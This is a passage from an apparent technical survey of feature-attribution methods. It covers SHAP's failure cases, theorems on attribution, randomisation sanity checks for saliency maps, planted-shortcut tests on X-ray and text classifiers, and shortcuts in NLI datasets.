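*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) covers the cases between this one and the worst. Its result applies to smooth models and to methods that are complete, linear and "sensitive", meaning that a feature with no effect on the model always scores zero. The scores then equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error of at most ½ × L × d × M. Here L measures how strongly the method's scores react to a change in the model, d is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature, so the error is zero when M is zero. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 features, so for images the bound is small only if the curvature is tiny.

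### A decisive feature that scores zero

Some researchers who define explanations in formal logic object to SHAP on different grounds. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −½ when feature 2 is 0 and 1½ when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1.

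SHAP needs the model's expected output when it knows only some of the features. If all four inputs are equally likely, the values are:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

The scores follow from the usual formula:

feature 1: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

feature 2: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output, and changing it is the only way to change the output, yet it scores zero. Feature 2 receives the entire attribution, although it makes no difference as long as feature 1 stays at 1. Feature 1 scores zero because learning its value before feature 2's raises the expected output by 0.25, learning it after feature 2's lowers the expected output by the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

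The outputs were chosen to make this happen. In reply to that criticism, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, proved that there are arbitrarily many such cases among classifiers with yes-or-no features. They also constructed continuous models with the same problem whose output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps. Their proofs assume that the features are independent and that all values are equally likely, which is not true of real pixels and words. The proofs also do not establish what share of trained models is affected.

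Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a smallest set of features that guarantees the output, and they call scores misleading when a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. SHAP instead measures the average effect of learning a feature's value. Its scores in the example measure that effect correctly, but they mislead a user who takes zero to mean "this made no difference", as most people would.

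*The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same researchers, traces the flaws solely to the function that assigns a value to each set of features, not to Shapley values themselves. The proposed replacement gives a set the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports that the flaw remains under a milder repair, which averages whether the output stays the same instead of averaging its numerical value.

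However, their correction does not solve the AND/OR problem. In the OR model, either phrase alone guarantees an output of 1, but the AND and average models require both. The correction gives each phrase a score of 0.5 in all three models.

In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compare the corrected rankings with SHAP's on trained models, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top few features. When SHAP's scores kept their signs, the mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of flowers, 0.37 for logistic regression on census data, and 0 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the comparison used only 20 images. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong given the decision tree's 0.84. Low overlap shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not which ranking is better,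 because the two methods measure different things.

### Correlated features and retrained models

A further result concerns rankings that should hold for more than one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. Either can do much of the other's work, so retraining with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the other one. They prove that no ranking can then be all of the following:

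- faithful: it matches the scores of each model;
- stable: it is the same for every retrained model;
- complete: it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The proof is short. Suppose one model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the debt ratio. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, and it has been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

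The theorem's weak point is its demand for stability across models. Someone who wants to know why this model rejected an application doesn't need a ranking that also fits models nobody deployed. If two networks recognize dogs by different ears, their maps should differ, and both can be faithful. The theorem matters when people use one model's scores to draw conclusions about the world or about a training procedure.

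Unlike most of these proofs, this one comes with a survey of how often the problem arises. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their formula for the problem's severity is less reliable. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as much as the other. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep.

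They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which brings reversals below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, but it may not describe the model that made the decision.

Caraker and colleagues also say the earlier theorem proves that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". This is wrong, because Shapley values have both properties. The theorem concerns what users can infer from methods that have both.

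### Advice that has to jump

An explanation can help a rejected applicant by showing what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can always point to a change that would alter the decision and also be robust, meaning that it gives similar scores to similar inputs.

An invented example shows the conflict. A lender accepts loan requests of up to 10,000, or of 20,000 and more, where a different product begins, and rejects those in between. Applicants can change the amount by at most 5,000. To be accepted, someone who asked for 14,900 must ask for less, and someone who asked for 15,100 must ask for more. If a positive score means "increase" and a negative one "decrease", the score must change sign between these nearly identical applications. Either it jumps, which means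 it is not robust, or it passes through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice.

Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, among others. They do not assume that scores are complete or linear, so changing the formula will not remove the conflict. Changing the form of the answer can help. They suggest, for instance, returning a set of attributions, which would let the lender in the example show both options. They also identify classes of models for which the conflict does not arise.

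### Transformers and sums of word scores

Word scores can predict exactly how much the output will drop when a word is removed only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of one contribution per word. People often read scores this way, expecting the output to drop by 0.3 when they remove a word that scored 0.3. But Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the networks behind BERT, GPT-2 and most current language models, cannot be additive except in trivial cases.

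The reason is that attention weights always sum to 1, so attention takes a weighted average of the words' internal representations. If a text contains only the word "perfect", repeated any number of times, the representations are identical and so is their average. The network therefore gives the same output for one copy, two copies or ten. An additive model that gives "perfect" a nonzero weight would have to change its output with every copy. The same argument applies to networks with more layers.

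This proof rests on a stronger simplification than the theorem on complete and linear methods does. It leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position in a real transformer. With them, a network could in principle distinguish one copy of a word from ten. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size could not use positional embeddings well enough to become additive, and they tested unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, so that the true log odds of the label (the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by that of the other) were a sum of the words' weights. Small fully connected networks learned the sum approximately, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared.

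If SHAP scores reflected the rule behind the data, the score for "perfect" would have been 1.5 at every text length. For BERT and GPT-2, it was too high on short texts and too low on long ones, so a researcher could not recover the rule from the scores. SHAP may still have described the networks accurately, because they had not learned the rule.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers. Its value v is the contribution it makes when it stands alone, and its importance s determines how much weight it gets among other words:

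log odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In an invented example, "the" has value 1 and importance −3, while "awful" has value −2 and importance 1. When the words appear together, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.98, so the log odds are about −1.95. "The" is mildly positive by itself but has almost no effect beside "awful". Leemann and colleagues found the same pattern in a real film review.

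In tests that removed up to ten words from a text, the two-number method predicted the change in output with up to 70% less error than the best competing method. On a standard test of ranking, which checks only whether the most important words come first, it tied with SHAP. The mismatch therefore harms forecasts of how much the output will change more than it harms a highlight that marks the top few words. The method also doesn't cover the joint effect of phrases, so for NLI it would still leave out how "sleeping" relates to "running".

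### Attribution from other axioms

If completeness causes trouble, one response is to give it up. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness and their sensitivity condition are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They begin with models so simple that the right explanation seems clear: the output is 1 inside a rectangle of input values and 0 outside. They assign scores to these and build up the scores of complicated models by addition. With two features that range from 0 to 1, one version gives:

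score(1) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when feature 1 keeps its value and the other feature takes every possible value. For the phrases above, which are simply present or absent, the corresponding average distinguishes the three models:

AND: ½(0 + 1) = 0.5

OR: ½(1 + 1) = 1

Average: ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.75

The drawback is that the scores no longer divide up the output. In the OR model, they sum to 2. The scores also leave out the model's output for a text that contains neither phrase, so a model that differed from the average model only by outputting 1 for the empty text would get the same scores.

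Assigning different scores to the simplest models produces different attribution methods, including several existing ones. The framework therefore makes the choice of assumptions explicit but does not determine which to choose. This is consistent with Sarpong and Commey's view that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

### Putting the question to the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers should define the question precisely, then evaluate the model on many inputs that bear on it. They prove that repeated evaluation can answer such questions with a known error rate. This requires running the model many times, whereas a gradient needs only one calculation, but it is often practical for a developer.

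For a simple question, a few hundred runs may be enough. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the NLI model keeps the label "contradiction" when the person and the place change. A program can produce variants such as "A woman is sleeping on a sofa" paired with "A woman is running", and the developer can count how often the label changes. If the label changes for at least 1% of the variants the program can produce, the chance that it stays the same in all of 300 random variants is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

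The answer holds only for the kinds of variants the developer sampled. A developer who varies only the person and place would not find the error with two men, one asleep and one running. A highlight can help the developer choose variants by suggesting which words to change. Repeated evaluation also requires access to the model, which a lender has but a rejected applicant usually does not.

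## Tests of image highlights on models whose cues are known

Proofs can show that attribution scores mislead for some models, but not how a method behaves on the image classifiers people actually train. Experiments can show this if the researcher knows in advance what a correct map would look like. Researchers don't know this for an ordinary photograph, because they don't know which pixels the network used. They therefore alter the network or its training images, so that they know either that the map should change or which areas it should highlight.

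### Randomising what the network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known tests of this kind. A network stores what it learns in its weights, so a map that explains a trained network must depend on those weights. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, recomputed the map for the same photograph, and compared the two maps. If the maps look alike, the method that produced them is insensitive to what the network learned.

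One test randomised the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and in separate runs randomised one layer at a time. Another test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that gives it the same maps as a properly trained network cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

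The maps were compared in several ways. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed too, so the stripes and pointed ears it highlighted in the "tiger cat" photograph are weak evidence that the network used them.

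When Integrated Gradients was applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero. Someone looking at a heatmap without signs could easily mistake the map of a randomised network for a real explanation.

The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are random. Convolution also contributes. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on the filter's responses in the small block around it. Those responses are the same throughout a uniform area and change at an edge, so outlines appear even with random filters.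 Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps strikingly resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. An edge detector would mark a dog's ears and muzzle, and many people would find the result convincing.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can fail the test because of the images used, even if its maps depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar maps are correct. They designed tasks in which the correct maps differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the group of objects that included the espresso. The maps covered only the espresso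 for the trained network but both halves for an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, which shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on the network in at least some settings. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a test both methods pass may be too weak to choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers measure the change. SSIM contains this factor:

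(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, and methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients, have an advantage.

They also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when a network's upper layers are randomised. The network then has the form g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map must not highlight the lake before or after randomisation.

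Binder and colleagues blurred regions of images and measured how well each method's maps predicted the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than gradients and Integrated Gradients, which reverses their order in the randomisation test. The researchers accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but they reject ranking methods by how much the maps change when the weights are randomised.

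### How researchers use the test now

Passing is necessary, but it does not show that a method's maps are informative. A method could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then colour the pixels with the output. It would pass because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but every map would be worthless. Sarpong and Commey warn that a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

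Researchers now mostly treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran it on Aurora, a weather-forecasting network, and found that every method's maps collapsed once the randomisation reached the input layers. The paper notes that this result does not establish the maps' scientific validity.

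The result still depends on the measure used to compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a medical image classifier's built-in maps before and after randomisation. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because smooth maps without negative values all score as similar on it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and instead reports rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions.

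Guided Backpropagation also remains in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a test of whether the map's highest point falls on the object, in which Guided Backpropagation scored 0.88 and Integrated Gradients 0.80. This test measures plausibility, and a method can do well on it without depending much on what the network learned.

### How to plant a shortcut

Randomisation can reveal that a map ignores the network. To find out whether a map marks the right thing, researchers need a network whose cue they know, and the usual way to get one is to plant a shortcut. The procedure has four steps:

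1. Add a mark to the training images of one class, for example a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray labelled "pre-puberty".
2. Train one network on the altered images and another on the originals.
3. Add the mark to test images that the network assigns to other classes, and count how many it now assigns to the marked class.
4. Compute the maps and check whether they fall on the mark.

The third step is essential because a map that misses the tag is wrong only if the network relied on the tag. The same design works with words planted in text.

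### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky and every dog on a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests without any animals, it gave the label that went with the background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

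Most of the maps clearly did mark the background. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with a mask that covered the background but not the animal. Thirteen methods reached an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. When the researchers weighted the mask by the map each method gave for the background alone, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This comparison is more lenient because it uses the method's own output as part of the standard, but random noise still scored almost exactly zero.

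Fifty-four participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with the shortcut. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model with the shortcut did not highlight the areas they expected, yet some still recommended it.

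The same study also tested wrong training labels, a fault that the maps did not reveal. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images and compared the maps of those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on the wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

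### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 study tested a shortcut that the researchers knew about. A developer usually has no such knowledge, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this the central question. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds, and planted a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They measured reliance with a "spurious score":

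score = P(network outputs the marked class once the cue is added | it output another class before)

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

They then used SSIM to measure three things:

- **Known cue:** how closely the shortcut network's map of a marked image matches a mask of the cue alone. High is good.
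- **Cause for concern:** how similar the two networks' maps are on images without the cue. High is bad, because a developer who looks only at clean images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two networks' maps are on marked images. High is bad, because the map then suggests reliance even where there is none.

By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

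When the cue was a tag in the image, the maps usually marked it, but they also marked the tag for networks that did not rely on it. The table gives the similarity between each map and the mask of the tag, first for the network that relied on the tag and then for the normal network.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
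| Knee X-rays | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the two numbers are nearly equal, and for plain gradients the normal network scores higher. A highlight on the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used the tag. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in both cases, as one would expect, because it behaves partly like an edge detector and printed letters have sharp edges. Results for the stripes are similar.

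On clean X-rays of hands, the cause-for-concern score for the tag was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean images do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The evidence for this is most direct for Guided Backpropagation. The other methods' lower scores mean that their maps differed between the two networks, but a developer with only one network could not make that comparison. Even with both maps, the developer would have to infer the tag from images that do not contain it.

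### Two hundred users, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad highlights. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "tag" that someone has defined with example images. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

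| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, highlights lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. They made people more cautious, but a tester who chooses 3 has not rejected the model. The warning did not lower the rating further. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the model. Concept scores have an advantage here because they name the cue, but someone must first think to test for it.

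### Why a blurred background is harder

The maps did much worse with the blur than with the tag. Across all three sets of images and all four methods, their similarity to a mask of the blurred area was between 0.13 and 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag.

Better maps would solve only part of this problem. Highlighting a tag practically identifies the cue, because the tag is a separate object in the picture. But blur is a property of a region, like the texture of the fur on the dog's head, so highlighting the region does not show that blur is the cue. Even if a perfect map marked the whole background, a developer might suspect the lawn, the fence or the lighting first. The planted skies and bamboo forests were also backgrounds, but their contents were the cue and were easy to recognize.

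To identify the blur as the cue, the developer would have to change only the blur, for example by blurring the backgrounds of other dog photographs and counting how often the label changes.

### Confirming a suspicion

Much of this evidence supports a more modest use of saliency maps. They can help confirm a cue that someone already suspects, if the cue is visible and confined to one place. LIME's highlights on the snow behind huskies are the standard example. For this use, Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper advises choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class that the cue is supposed to indicate. A developer who examines only clean images, or the map for another class, can miss a shortcut that the method would have marked.

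The false alarms limit even this use, since a map may mark a tag that the network ignores. A developer who suspects that the network relies on a tag can check without a map by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many labels change, which is how the researchers established reliance. Maps are more useful when the cue is hard to add or remove convincingly, such as a drain in a chest X-ray, or when nobody suspects a cue yet and a highlight in an odd place leads someone to look for one.

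### Searching whole datasets and training images

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) combines the maps of a whole test set, because patterns are easy to miss in maps inspected one at a time. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise blond hair from photographs of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The network could therefore label almost all of these photographs correctly by using gender as a shortcut.

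Their method compares this network with two others, one trained to recognise blond hair on a more balanced set of photographs and one trained to recognise gender. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution score, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then computes a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation(e_audited, e_gender)

Each e is the part of a network's ranking that the balanced network's ranking does not predict. A high ρ means that the audited network and the gender network rank the same regions higher than recognising hair requires.

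The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, where the hidden cue was gender or sex. They fell as the researchers added exceptions to the training data. On faces, the regions responsible included the lower part of the face. Reducing the weight of such regions raised one network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 20.8% to 74.8%, whereas using randomly shifted maps left it at about 21%. Another network improved only from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, one network gained about four percentage points and the other lost about one, perhaps because signs of disease have no fixed place in those images.

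The method can thus locate cues that people cannot see, but it needs roughly aligned images and a label for the suspected attribute. Researchers can use it to find where gender enters the decision only if they already suspect that gender plays a role.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, study a cue that is missing from the image being explained. They put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but not of cows. The network then often labelled ordinary sheep as cows because the square was absent. Grad-CAM marked the sheep in these test images and could not mark the missing square.

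Their method looks for the explanation in the training data. It scores each training image by how similarly that image and the test image would change the network's weights:

S = cos(∇θ L(training image), ∇θ L(test image))

L is the network's error on an image, and ∇θ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of how sensitive S is to each pixel. In the sheep experiment, the most influential training images contained the square, and their maps marked it.

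To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the top 10% of pixels in a training image and trained a network for one more step on the reduced image. The error on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels. This approach requires the training data and the network's weights, so it suits a model's developer better than a customer.

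### From planted to natural shortcuts

A planted tag is an easy test because it looks the same every time, lies apart from the object and almost guarantees the label. The 2022 study also kept only networks that followed the cue at least 85% of the time. Accidental shortcuts can be weak, vary from image to image and overlap with the object, and a network may combine several of them with proper evidence. Finding a planted tag therefore does not show how well a method would detect cues from hospital scanners or skin tone, though missing a planted blur is good reason to doubt that it would find a subtler cue.

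Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for natural shortcuts in 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a network's prediction and showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be separate from the main object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. The workers also saw images altered to strengthen the feature, which clearly showed that it responded to the wires.

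Nobody planted these cues, so there is no mask to compare a map with. Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the loss of accuracy in other networks. For the class "drake", a male duck, adding noise to the regions outside the bird reduced a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding it to the bird reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the surroundings, though it does not identify what in them mattered. Singla and Feizi note that their approach may miss cues that have no particular location, such as gender or race.

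## Tests of text highlights, with natural language inference as the hard case

Researchers can delete or add a word without deciding where it begins and ends, as they must with a patch of an image. Most tests of text highlights either delete words or add them. These tests work reasonably well when one or two words decide the label, but less well for natural language inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

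### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the ideas of a comprehensive and a sufficient highlight into two scores. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model relied on the marked words, and low sufficiency, meaning those words alone nearly preserve the probability. The example below uses invented probabilities to compare two highlights of the text about the sleeping man on the bench.

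| Highlight | Full text | Without the highlight | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping", "running" | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| "man", "bench" | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Attribution methods produce scores for every word, not a fixed highlight. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. They also scored words at random for comparison. These are their results for a BERT-based classifier on e-SNLI, the NLI dataset with human highlights:

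| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.357 |

LIME did best on all three measures. Attention barely beat random scores on comprehensiveness and did worse than random on sufficiency. Part of LIME's lead may come from the test, which checks scores by removing words, the same way LIME computes them.

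### What deletion does to a sentence pair

Both scores depend on deleting words, which produces unnatural inputs. When the NLI example is cut down to its highlight, the premise is just "sleeping" and the hypothesis is just "running". The model was trained on whole sentences, so its output on these two words may be weak evidence of how it processed the originals.

The error can make a highlight look either less or more sufficient than it is. The probability may fall because the fragment is odd, which makes a faithful highlight look insufficient. The model may also tend to output "contradiction" for fragments, so that almost any highlight of a contradictory pair looks sufficient. Comparison with random highlights corrects for some of this, because random deletion also produces fragments, but it doesn't identify the right highlight.

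### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided the problem of the unknown right answer by planting shortcuts in text, much as other researchers planted tags in X-rays. They inserted artificial words such as "#0" and "#1" into film reviews and online comments, and set the labels by one of three rules:

- **Single word:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
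- **Word in context:** the same, but only if another special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The added examples made each training set 20% larger. Models trained on these larger sets reached at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts that contained the shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The models trained on the larger sets therefore used the planted words, and a good method should rank those words at the top.

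The next table gives precision for BERT, the share of the top one or two words that were planted. Each range covers three datasets.

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, masked-text baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
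| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

The best and worst rows start from the same gradients. Each word has a list of gradient numbers, one for each number in its embedding, and the list must be reduced to a single score. For the list (3, −4), the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but the mean is −0.5 because the positive and negative numbers largely cancel. Earlier studies had used the mean, and this choice alone could make a good method look useless.

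The ranking also changed with the model. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, gradient length found only about half of the planted words when the rule involved two of them. Gradient × input, which did badly on BERT, scored perfectly on the LSTM for single words, but between 0.35 and 0.76 when a word counted only in context. These results are of little use now for choosing a method, because researchers have moved on to larger models that generate text. They still show that a method may work on one model and fail on another.

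In the ordered-pair test, a highlight with perfect precision marks "#0" and "#1" but looks the same whichever word comes first. A developer would have to compare several texts and their labels to learn that the label depends on the order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that highlights do not reveal a model's logic, and they chose word-based shortcuts because these suit highlights. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

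### Shortcuts in NLI data

NLI models can learn shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in the data. Most of the research uses SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each premise, people wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither, and their wording habits became clues to the label. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites Gururangan and colleagues' finding that "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, "friends" and "old" very often in neutral ones, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailed ones. A model that never saw the premise got 67% of the labels right, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

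A highlight can hide this shortcut. In an invented example, the premise is "Two men are talking" and the hypothesis is "Two friends are talking". A sound model outputs "neutral" because the premise doesn't establish that the men are friends. A shallow model outputs "neutral" because "friends" usually goes with that label. Both outputs depend mostly on "friends", so a faithful method can mark that one word for both models. The shallow model would still output "neutral" if the premise were "Two friends are talking in a café", although the correct label would then be "entailment".

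Another shortcut is word overlap, the rule that a hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests for this rule with hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but often do not follow from it. Suppose the premise is "The dog by the fence chased the cat" and the hypothesis is "The dog chased the cat". The overlap rule and a sound model both output "entailment", and both depend on "dog", "chased" and "cat" in the two sentences. If the hypothesis becomes "The cat chased the dog", the overlap rule still outputs "entailment", but the sound model does not.

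Scoring word pairs instead of separate words would not distinguish the two models on the first hypothesis, because both would link "dog" with "dog", "chased" with "chased" and "cat" with "cat". The models differ in whether they check who chased whom, and no single word corresponds to that check. As with the AND, OR and average models, the difference appears only when someone changes the input.

Asking a model for a reason exposes the hypothesis-only shortcut more clearly than asking for a label. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone. The first network labeled 66 of the first 100 test examples correctly. On the same examples, the second network's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The wording of a hypothesis often indicates the label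 but rarely contains the reason, which also depends on the premise.

### How people highlighted e-SNLI

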